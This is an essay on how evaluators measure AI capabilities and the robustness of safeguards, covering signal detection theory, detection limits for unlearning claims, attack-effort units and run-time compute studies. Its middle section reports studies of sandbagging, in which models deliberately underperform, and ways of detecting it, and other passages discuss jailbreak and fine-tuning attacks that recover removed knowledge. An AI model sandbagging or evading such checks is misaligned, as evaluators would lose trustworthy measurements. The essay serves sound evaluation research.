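Detection theory displaced the older idea that a stimulus must cross a fixed threshold before anyone can perceive it. *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds* explains one version of that idea, high-threshold theory, in which a strong enough stimulus puts the observer in a "detect" state and leads to a correct report. Otherwise the observer can only guess, so false alarms are wrong guesses. The share of stimuli that the observer really detected is (H − F)/(1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

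For the listener in the table, this correction for guessing gives 71% before the change and 22% after it, although the listener's sensitivity is the same. The correction therefore doesn't remove the effect of the listener's caution.

The two theories also predict different results when experimenters encourage an observer to say "yes" more or less often. High-threshold theory predicts that the plot of hits against false alarms, called an ROC curve, will be a straight line, while detection theory predicts a curve. Swets (1961), in *Is There a Sensory Threshold?*, brought the dispute to a wide scientific audience, and Green and Swets set out detection theory in a 1966 textbook. According to *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, the curved plots from real observers convinced generations of researchers.

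In 1963 the psychologist Duncan Luce defended threshold theory by proposing that the threshold might be low enough for noise to cross it, so some false alarms would not be guesses. Another test of the theories gives observers a second choice after a wrong answer. If they detected nothing the first time, this choice should be a pure guess. *Contrast discrimination* reports that a low-threshold model can fit such second choices, though not quite as well as two rival models. In research on memory, *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* accepts that ROC curves are almost always curved but warns against relying on their shape alone. One reason is that researchers often build the curve from confidence ratings, and people in the same mental state may give different ratings.

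The choice of theory can change the measured threshold. LaMagna, Umino and Solessio (2024), in *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, trained seven mice to poke their noses into one hole after a dim flash and another if there was no flash. With the high-threshold correction for guessing, the mice's thresholds varied 13-fold and correlated strongly with how readily each mouse reported a flash. When LaMagna and colleagues instead defined the threshold as the intensity at which d′ equals 1, the thresholds varied sixfold and did not depend on this bias.

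Researchers can therefore still report a threshold, but they choose where on the curve to put it. *Signal-detection methods in personality and perception*, a review of older research, similarly criticises traditional thresholds as arbitrarily defined and dependent on how they are measured. The effort needed to bring a model's score to 50% is this kind of threshold, because the model need not change abruptly at that point.

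### Refusals, readiness to act and lost knowledge

An evaluator could apply detection theory to hazardous knowledge by showing a model true and false statements about pathogens and asking which are true. If the developer had only made the model reluctant to confirm such statements, the model would confirm fewer true ones and fewer false ones, so the criterion c would rise and the sensitivity d′ would stay the same. If the developer had removed the knowledge, d′ should fall towards zero.

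Several researchers measured d′ and c in language models in 2026, though for other decisions. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) treated an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as a "yes". Its d′ measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, so a high value is desirable, but it does not measure what the model knows.

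Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing (average c of 0.30) than when it emphasised answering (0.55). For a model with a d′ of 2.4, the prompt that emphasises refusing would raise refusals from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. The kind of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in c that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% for d′. The results for the three proprietary models are rough because each received only 28 to 30 requests per prompt configuration.

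Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether models can recognize when to act. Their 1,880 main questions were about whether an action would be wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Among 44 open models, sensitivity rose with size within a family, but the criterion had no consistent relation to size across families. They then used activation steering to make models more ready to act, and trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. This training built the shift in criterion into the weights without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion.

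A developer therefore can't point to changed weights as proof that knowledge has gone, because the change may affect only the criterion.

A fall in sensitivity doesn't prove that a skill is lost either. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but assistant training lowered the d′ of the models' answers by 0.34 on average, so the answers made less use of information that was still there. Suppression could likewise lower d′ on hazardous knowledge without removing the knowledge, so it takes other evidence to show that the knowledge is missing.

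Asking a model about its own behaviour is not a reliable substitute for testing it. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measures how well models predict their own refusals. The models' sensitivity (d′) dropped substantially for borderline requests, most of all in GPT-5.2. These are the requests whose outcomes an evaluator would find hardest to guess.

### Does sensitivity stay the same when bias changes?

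In theory, a change in bias alone doesn't affect d′. Laubrock tested this by telling the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. Changing the stated percentage shifted c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of 72 comparisons, but in only 3 of the 14 where the models gave a mixture of answers in every condition. If d′ changes by 0.1 or 0.2 after unlearning, a change in bias alone might explain it.

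Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, has a larger effect. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing it only shifts the criterion. Three models gave 168,000 answers to factual questions across seven temperatures, and Cacioli measured sensitivity as how well the probability a model assigned to its answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Higher temperatures moved the criterion but also increased sensitivity, for every model and both sets of questions. The accuracy of one model, Llama-3-Base, fell from 59.2% to 33.6% on one set. Temperature changes the answers themselves, so the model is no longer judging the same material. Sensitivity defined this way can rise while accuracy falls, so the result depends heavily on how the signal is defined.

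The formula for d′ can also create an apparent change, because it assumes that both bell curves have the same width. In all 42 of Cacioli's conditions, the curve for right answers was wider. Suppose it is 1.67 times as wide as the curve for wrong answers, and their peaks are two of the narrower curve's standard deviations apart. If the criterion moves from 0.5 to 2 of these standard deviations above the lower peak, the calculated d′ rises from 1.4 to 2.0, although neither curve has moved. The area under the ROC curve measures sensitivity without this assumption, but estimating it requires confidence ratings or several criteria.

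Forced choice avoids the criterion, and WMDP is already a forced-choice test. The format can change scores substantially. Llama-3-Base answered 80.4% of 2,000 questions correctly when Cacioli gave it four options for each, compared with 59.2% on open questions from the same source. Guessing explains part of this gap, and so does the scoring of the open questions, which marked many correct answers wrong.

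### Scores below chance

Forced-choice tests still rely on the model picking the option it has the most evidence for. A model that is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) may pick another one.

Clinicians have the same problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. They can show a patient some pictures, then later pair each one with a new picture and ask which of the two the patient saw. Someone with no memory of the pictures will get about half right by guessing. On 100 questions, a guesser gets 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a score that low suggests the patient knows the answers and is avoiding them.

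Cacioli (2026) points out in *Below-Chance Blindness* that even people who feign a deficit rarely score below chance. A below-chance score can be strong evidence of withholding, but a patient who scores at chance or above may still be feigning.

Cacioli tried the test on three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, telling each to "deliberately underperform" on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected from guessing. The significance threshold was strict, to allow for the 12 comparisons, and a model with a true accuracy of 6% would have met it only about half of the time. But the lowest score was 15.6%, so a looser threshold would not have changed the result.

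Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama's scores fell because it favoured options E and F, regardless of which answer was right. When Cacioli told the models to pick the least likely answer, Qwen scored 2.4% in economics, down from 54.6% when it answered normally. Qwen could evidently avoid right answers, but it did not do so when told to underperform.

Because the options had been in a fixed order, Llama's preference might have come from the content of E and F. Cacioli's *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) tested this by rotating the options. Llama chose E for 51.2% of the questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. With rotated options, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. However, the main preregistered test was inconclusive, because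 it required Llama to keep the same letter for more than half of the questions, and Llama did so for only 37.3%.

These figures also give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′). If a tenth of the correct answers were at E, Llama chose E 72% of the time when it was right and about 47% of the time when it was wrong, so d′ was about 0.65. A model with Llama's normal accuracy of 38% and no favourite letter would have a d′ of about 1.2. Llama therefore still made some use of what it knew, but withholding lowered its measured sensitivity as well as changing its bias.

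Cacioli suggests looking for uneven use of the answer letters as a sign of sandbagging. This worked for one model under a very explicit instruction. A more capable model could avoid right answers without favouring any letter.

A model can also score below chance without failing on purpose. In Laubrock's study, the assistant version of Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −1.09 for short chat messages. A bias towards answering "human" could not produce this, because it would affect all messages alike. The model used the evidence backwards, for example by treating long words as a sign of AI. A score below chance therefore shows that a model's answers depend on relevant information, but it does not show that the model is hiding anything.

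Another approach is to look at which questions a model gets wrong. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistic that flags patterns of answers that fit no single level of ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. The statistic caught models that underperformed on selected questions but largely missed those that underperformed on everything, which would look much like honest models with less ability.

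If evaluators have the weights, they can also intervene inside the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) used prompts and several kinds of training to make three models sandbag. It then set the component of the activations that carried the sandbagging, at a single layer, to the value it has when the model answers honestly. This restored the full capability in all three models. Such a recovery is much stronger evidence of withholding than a low score, but the paper tested models that had been made to sandbag, and a failed intervention would not prove that the skill was gone.

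### The evaluator as a detector

Comparing a model's score with chance is a signal detection problem. The signal is any skill the model has left, and the noise is its luck in guessing. A false alarm is reporting skill in a model that only guesses, and a miss is certifying that the skill is gone when some remains.

Analysts who measure radioactivity or traces of chemicals have standard ways to handle both errors. Currie defined three limits in 1968, which *Detection limits should be a thing of the past in gamma-ray spectrometry* summarises:

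- The critical limit is the reading above which the analyst reports that something is there.
- The detection limit is the true amount that the analyst can expect to detect.
- The quantification limit is the amount that the analyst can measure with satisfactory precision.

The detection limit has to be higher than the critical limit, because a true amount exactly at the critical limit gives a reading below it about half the time. *Determination of X-ray detection limit and applications in perovskite X-ray detectors* notes that many international standards and regulations now include Currie's formulas.

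The same limits apply to a test with four-option questions. A guesser's score on n questions has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/n), or 4.3 percentage points for 100 questions. The table compares a test of that size with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Its figures allow 5% false alarms and 5% misses, and assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses among all four options. The quantification limit is the amount at which the standard error is a tenth of the amount measured, which is a common convention.

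| | 100 questions | 1,273 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error of a guesser's score | 4.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Critical limit (score) | 33% | 27.1% |
| Detection limit (expected score) | 41% | 29.2% |
| Answers known at the detection limit | 21% | 5.5% |
| Answers known at the quantification limit | 61% | 18% |

A model has to know about a fifth of the answers for the 100-question test to have a 95% chance of detecting its knowledge (the test's statistical power). If the model knows a tenth, the power is only about 50%. A developer who reports that a model is "at chance" on such a test may therefore have missed a good deal of knowledge. Even a score of exactly 25 out of 100 has an upper 95% limit of about 33%, the expected score of a model that knows roughly 11% of the answers.

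To support a claim of removal, the developer should show that this upper limit lies below an agreed maximum. If that maximum is low, the test must be very large. Detecting a model that knows 2% of the answers, with the same error rates, would take about 9,200 questions, and all of WMDP has 3,668.

Better statistics do not help if the assumed floor is wrong. Li and colleagues reported that Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on biology after unlearning. That is above the critical limit of 27.1%, so it is unlikely to be luck, but clues in the answer options, such as their length, could explain it.

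Chemists deal with this by measuring a blank, a sample known to contain none of the substance. *Uncertainties of particulate organic carbon concentrations in the mesopelagic zone* uses empty tin capsules as blanks. The critical limit is the mean of the blanks plus t·s, where s is their standard deviation and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of blanks. The detection limit is the mean plus 2t·s.

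For language models, the blank would be a set of comparable reference models that never learned the subject. Suppose five of them average 27% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Since t is 2.13 for five blanks, the critical limit is 30.2% and the detection limit is 33.4%. These limits account for clues in the options and chance differences between the models, which the calculation from pure guessing leaves out.

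The size of the test also affects how resistant a safeguard appears. The imaginary Model C had a half-recovery effort of 100 steps, and its score rose from 25% towards 65%. It reaches the detection limit of the larger test after about 12 steps of fine-tuning, but takes about 65 steps to reach the limit of the 100-question test. An evaluator using the smaller test could report that the model had resisted 50 steps of fine-tuning when it had already regained a third of its recoverable range.

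### When no attack succeeds

In tests of refusal, evaluators often see no successes at all. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is roughly 3/n. With no successes, the limit is 14% after 20 attempts, 1.0% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. For five failed training runs, the formula gives the 45% limit in the earlier example.

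A success rate of 1% per attempt may still be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. At that rate, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The attempts also have to be independent. If 300 attempts consist of ten prompts with 30 trivial rewordings each, and the rewordings of a prompt all succeed or fail together, only ten of the attempts are independent and the limit is 26%.

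Finally, the scorer has to recognise a success. When humans checked the automatic scoring in Cacioli's temperature experiment, they found that it accepted few wrong answers but often rejected correct ones, with a missed-match rate of 30.1%. If the scorer in an attack test missed 30% of successes, finding none in 300 attempts would give an upper limit on the success rate of 1.4% instead of 1.0%.

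## What should count as effort?

The curves so far have measured effort in training steps, and refusal tests usually count attempts. Both are easy to count, but neither shows what resources an attacker needs, and the choice of unit can change which safeguard looks stronger.

### Steps, examples, tokens and operations

The experimenter chooses how many examples the model processes in each training step. The table compares three invented runs of 100 steps, with 512 tokens per example.

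| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters in the model | 7 billion | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Examples per step | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Examples processed | 800 | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Tokens processed | 0.41 million | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Computing operations | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

All three runs fall at the same point on an axis of steps, but a safeguard that survives Run 3 has withstood 80 times as much compute as one that survives Run 1.

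The last row uses a rule from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which estimates that training takes about 6·P·D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each parameter and token, roughly two of the six operations are used to read the token and four to work out the adjustments. The Commission also accepts a hardware estimate, which multiplies the number of processors, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed in use. Either estimate may be off by 30%, which is a small error on an axis that covers several powers of ten.

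By this rule, the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models come to about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for a model with 7 billion parameters. One of the Commission's examples, a language model about half that size, took nearly 6,000 times as many operations to train from scratch. Low-rank fine-tuning trains only a small number of parameters, but it still needs about four operations per token for each of the model's parameters, instead of six, because the calculation has to pass through all the frozen weights. Most of the saving is in memory.

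Counting examples is useful when data are scarce, but the 800 examples in Run 1 could be 800 different texts or 80 texts repeated ten times. Both take the same compute to process, though 800 different texts may be much harder to obtain.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effort of an attack as the number of operations it used divided by the number used to pretrain the model. The attacks added short strings of tokens to texts to make classifiers mislabel them, and the models had 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The attack success rate rose smoothly with effort. The researchers plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of effort. A straight line on such a plot is a log-logistic curve with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%.

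Dividing an attack's compute by pretraining compute hides the effect of model size, because both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If two models learned from the same amount of text and one is ten times as large, the same attack takes the same fraction of pretraining compute for both, but ten times as much compute in total for the larger one. Howe and colleagues also had to adjust some of their axes by hand because of a bug in the code that estimated operations. Publishing the raw operation counts next to any converted unit seems wise.

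### Queries, expert hours, money and data

For a closed model, the natural unit of effort is the query, because the developer can see and limit queries. But one query may produce ten tokens or a million, so the number of tokens processed at run time is a better measure of compute. A model with P parameters uses about 2P operations for each token it reads or writes, a third of the operations needed to train on that token. Prompt search and fine-tuning can therefore be compared by the compute they use, though equal compute need not mean equal difficulty.

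Human work is harder to convert because a figure in expert hours depends on what people already know when the test takes place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, looked for universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across many harmful requests) in two models released six months apart. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. The first attack used a publicly known weakness, while the expert had to invent the second. If the new jailbreak became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

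Staff time can also substitute for computing. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, for a set of cyber tasks. The best version reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a basic scaffold needed. If the two weeks cost $8,000 and a run with the basic scaffold costs $10, the improvement saves $8.70 a run and pays for itself after about 920 runs.

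Money can measure computing, queries and wages on one scale, but prices change. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) noted that the estimated cost of running OpenAI's o3 model on one puzzle from the ARC-AGI test rose from $20 to $200 within months, for the same result. Anyone who reports effort in dollars should therefore give the date, the prices and the underlying counts.

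A single total can also hide whether an attacker pays once or for every answer. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) separated these costs in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a review of ways to improve trained models. Fine-tuning was a one-time cost, typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training. Better prompting needed no training, but some methods made each answer 100 times as expensive. These estimates exclude human labour.

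Davidson and colleagues compared the benefits of elicitation methods by estimating how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. By this measure, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute on one collection of language tests. This "compute-equivalent gain" is a shared unit for what elicitation achieves. It belongs on the vertical axis of a response curve and doesn't measure how much effort someone spent.

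The split between one-off and repeated costs matters because attackers differ in how many answers they want. Suppose fine-tuning costs $100 plus 1 cent per answer, while a run-time search costs $5 per answer. The search is cheaper for up to 20 answers. Ord (2025) observes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as obtaining information about biological weapons, can afford a large run-time budget for each.

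Access to data does not fit any of these scales. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that eliciting a latent capability may take very little data and compute, so people with few resources could do it. Teaching a model a capability it never learned requires the right documents, and extra compute cannot replace them.

### The best result at each budget

Nobody can measure P(x), the highest score that any attack could reach for an effort of x. Evaluators can instead measure the envelope: the best result at each total budget over all the methods they tried. For a budget B,

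E(B) = max over methods a of V_a(B)

where V_a(B) is the expected best score from method a when the attacker spends B in total. This total includes failed runs and the search for good settings, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be.

The cost of searching is easy to overlook. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, estimate it from the scores that a random search produces anyway. If F(v) is the share of settings that scored v or less, and F(v⁻) the share that scored less than v, the expected best score from n random settings is

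Σ v · [F(v)ⁿ − F(v⁻)ⁿ]

Suppose that five settings of one attack score 26%, 28%, 30%, 45% and 60%, and that each run costs $20. If the attacker picks a setting at random for each run, with repeats allowed, the expected best score is 37.8% for $20, 44.6% for $40 and 53.9% for $100. Reporting "60% for $20" would be accurate only for an attacker who already knew the best setting.

The formula allows the same setting to be drawn twice, so its estimate is slightly low. The best of two different settings averages 46.3% here. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) critiques this estimator, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands for such curves without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. These bands need a lot of data. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) found that, with 48 settings, they stopped being informative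 beyond a budget of eight.

Which method is best often depends on the budget. In one of Dodge and colleagues' comparisons, a simple text classifier had higher expected accuracy when the experimenter could try fewer than ten settings, and a neural network did better with more. An envelope would follow the simple classifier's curve at small budgets and the neural network's at larger ones.

Whether to count the search for good settings depends partly on who the attacker is. Once someone publishes good settings, others can use them without searching, so a careful evaluator could draw one envelope that includes the search and another that excludes it. The European Commission's rules for counting training compute include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, but exclude exploratory research. An elicitation study with the same exclusion could miss most of the first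 attacker's effort. TamperBench, a test suite for fine-tuning attacks, includes a search over settings in its procedure.

### When one axis is enough

Drawing the envelope against a single axis means converting every kind of effort into the same unit, and the conversion rate can change which attack is cheaper. Suppose two attacks reach the same score. The first takes 10 hours of expert work and $5 of computing, and the second takes 1 hour and $400. If an hour costs $30, the first is cheaper, at $305 against $430. At $100 an hour, the second is cheaper, at $500 against $1,005. The order switches at about $44 an hour.

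A single axis is safe when the methods differ in only one resource, for instance when they use the same documents and the same few hours of work but different amounts of computing. It is also defensible when the evaluator states the exchange rates between resources and finds that the conclusion holds under any plausible change in them. Where a resource isn't for sale, as with restricted data or the weights of a closed model, each kind of access needs its own envelope. The axis label should then specify the access, as in "dollars of computing, with public documents and open weights".

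### The AI Security Institute's study of run-time computing

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measures how scores rise when AISI lets models use more tokens on each task. It covers seven benchmarks and 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Six of the models took all five main benchmarks. The other two benchmarks are sets of cyber tasks from earlier AISI tests, one taken by ten models and the other by five. The study tested ordinary ability, and nobody had tried to remove the tested skills from the models.

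On the main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, a summary replaced its earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if another model judged three answers in a row to be essentially the same. In one condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was right (or, in medicine, its partial score). In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. Every model made five runs per task in each condition.

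The table gives the gain from the upper end of the usual published budget to the largest budget tested, averaged over models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
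| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The FrontierMath figure is rough because the test had only 12 problems and the average gain was about 1.4 problems. The small gain on SWE-Bench Pro partly reflects its starting point of 16 million tokens, since most of the improvement came at smaller budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

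McFadyen and colleagues say that a curve has reached a plateau if it is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this from the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score in percentage points and "cap" is the largest budget. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if it gained less than 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs of each, 0.3 points is 1.5 runs out of 500. On FrontierMath, a single late success out of 60 runs adds 1.7 points, so the curve counts as flat only if there were no late successes. The authors call the rule descriptive, and a safety claim based on it would need an interval around g.

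By this rule, all six models plateaued on HealthBench within the usual budget, and none did on TerminalBench. All ten models were still improving on the larger set of cyber tasks at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

### Plateaus that come from the protocol

A flat curve may show only that the test gave the model no good way to use more tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues warn. In their tests without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model was repeating itself. Few of these runs exhausted their tokens, so a larger budget could hardly have changed the result.

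HealthBench is the clearest case. Extra tokens added almost nothing after the first 16,000, but allowing repeated answers raised the share of conversations with a good answer by 14 percentage points. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate runs raised the share with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, so the model had not reached its limit when extra tokens stopped helping.

Whether a token budget is better spent on one long run or several short ones depends on its size. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the budget had to reach 9 to 10 million tokens, and three of the newest models did worse when the researchers divided it. An envelope over run-time methods should therefore include both single long runs and sets of short ones.

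An evaluator should also count a reliable way of checking answers as one of the attacker's resources. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly added 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a real user would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and the user would have to know which one to believe. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. Checking is easier for some attackers than others, since someone who breaks into a computer can see that the attack worked, while someone asking about a pathogen usually can't check the answer as easily.

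McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of run-time compute, describing the protocol, and comparing models over the same wide range of budgets. They regard their own curves as conservative lower bounds because they used a single scaffold and simple methods.

The total spent is a poor measure of the effort needed when a curve levels off. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, explains that METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, deliberately runs them far past the point where performance stops improving. Ord instead looks for a "saturation point", where a 10% increase in cost increases the length of tasks an agent can complete by only 1%. These percentages are arbitrary, as Ord says, but reporting such a point would keep evaluators from overstating the effort a capability requires just because they tested for longer than necessary.

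### The cyber tests with Irregular

AISI and the security company Irregular had already found signs that testing with small budgets underestimates models' cyber skills. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes their joint work, in which AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step of an agent's work. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Models released in November 2025 used the extra budget better than older ones did.

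Individual runs were cheap. At AISI's limit, they cost around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost under $60. Irregular's averages ranged from less than $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for some hard ones. Evaluators' main expense came from the number of tasks and repetitions.

Irregular proposes measuring effort by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, and rises again at very large ones, where money is spent on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker who can keep trying. However, an average over many tasks can be low even if some of them need far longer runs, so this minimum doesn't show the hardest task that can be completed.

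The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimated the length of cyber task, measured in human working time, that one recent model completes 80% of the time. The estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A safety test that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate what models can do by more each year. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving new kinds of task.

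The samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI notes that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. Such results form a straight line on a logarithmic effort axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. If the line continued, gaining another 25 points would require a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

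In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord argues that a straight line on these charts looks like steady progress but means that costs are growing exponentially. A straight line isn't evidence of a clever method either, because researchers who ran a model up to thousands of times and kept the best solution also got nearly straight lines, at least between scores of about 20% and 80%.

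Ord also objects to comparing models that used different amounts of computing. OpenAI's o3 scored far higher on ARC-AGI than the earlier o1, but the published results did not include both models at the same level of computing. The low-compute version of o3 used more than 10 times as much computing as the lowest-compute version of o1, and the high-compute version used over 1,000 times as much. These gaps look modest on a logarithmic axis. The o3 models had also received extra training for this test. The same problem would arise if a developer tested an old safeguard with up to 100 steps of fine-tuning and a new one only with 1,000 or more.

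A logarithmic axis is still the right choice for many response curves, since tolerances can range from ten steps to ten thousand. It also separates three kinds of change that Ord distinguishes: a sideways shift (a change in the log-logistic curve's half-recovery effort), a different slope (a change in h) and a different plateau (a change in the ceiling).

A sideways shift is the least durable of these for a safeguard, because it multiplies the attacker's costs by a constant, and costs tend to fall. Ord assumed in early 2025 that computing costs for a given result would fall about fourfold a year. At that rate, a safeguard that makes an attack ten times as expensive would lose its advantage in about 20 months, and one that makes it 1,000 times as expensive would lose it in about five years. Falling costs would not raise a lowered ceiling, though a new method of attack could.

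Labeling the axis with actual costs, such as $1, $100 and $10,000, removes some of the false impression. Zero has no logarithm, so the model's score when someone simply asks it needs a separate mark to the left of the curve.

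## Is the recovered skill old or newly taught?

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new, so a score that rises during an attack doesn't prove that the skill was still in the weights. A model that has never seen Korean will start to write it after enough training on Korean text. To tell a hidden skill from a missing one, an evaluator can run the same attack on a reference model that never learned the skill and compare the two curves.

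The table gives invented scores for a reference model and a treated model, whose developer tried to remove a skill. Both curves have a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 65% and a slope h of 1. The half-recovery effort is 150 steps for the treated model and 1,000 for the reference model.

| Fine-tuning steps | Treated model | Reference model | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
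| 50 | 35.0% | 26.9% | 8.1 |
| 400 | 54.1% | 36.4% | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 59.8% | 45.0% | 14.8 |
| 10,000 | 64.4% | 61.4% | 3.0 |

At zero steps both models score at chance, and by 10,000 steps the attack has taught the reference model most of the material. An evaluator who compared the models at only one of these step counts would see little or no difference.

### Savings

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made the earliest comparison of this kind in his 1885 book on memory. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and measured how much work it took to learn them again. His measure was the share of the original work that he saved:

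savings = (original effort − relearning effort) / original effort

After a month he still saved about a fifth of the work. Savings can therefore reveal a memory that is too weak for recall.

In the table, the reference model needs 1,000 steps to reach 45% and the treated model needs 150, so savings are 85%. The unit of effort cancels out if both runs use the same batch size and the models are the same size. Savings are 85% at every score here because the curves have the same slope. If the slopes differed, savings would depend on the score chosen, so a report of savings should state that score.

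One run of each model gives only a rough figure. If luck could halve or double either step count, savings could be anywhere from 40% to 96%. If the reference model has not reached the target when training stops at step 10,000, the result is censored, and savings are at least 98.5%.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind with language models. The experimenters fine-tuned models until they became bad at predicting stories with a plot twist, then trained them on such stories again. The models relearned from far fewer examples than a control model needed to learn, and ended with a lower prediction error.

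Ebbinghaus could compare the time he took to relearn a list with the time he had first taken to learn it. Nobody knows how many steps of pretraining a language model spent on virology, so the original effort has to be estimated by training a second model that never learned the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, say that relearning time means little without this comparison, and that such a model is hard to obtain because pretraining is expensive. Models pretrained on data with the subject filtered out can be used where they exist.

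They also warn that some defences deliberately make fine-tuning slower. A model with such a defence could show zero or negative savings and still have all the knowledge. An evaluator could check for this by teaching both models an unrelated harmless skill. If the treated model is slow to learn that as well, its slow recovery is weak evidence of what is in its weights.

### Testing on independent facts

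Deeb and Roger avoid the need for a second model by changing what the attacker trains on. They divide the facts a developer wanted to remove into five groups, make the model unlearn all of them, fine-tune it on four groups and test it on the fifth. The facts are independent, so nobody could work out one from the others. Learning that a battle took place in 1916, for example, doesn't help a model work out when an unrelated treaty was signed.

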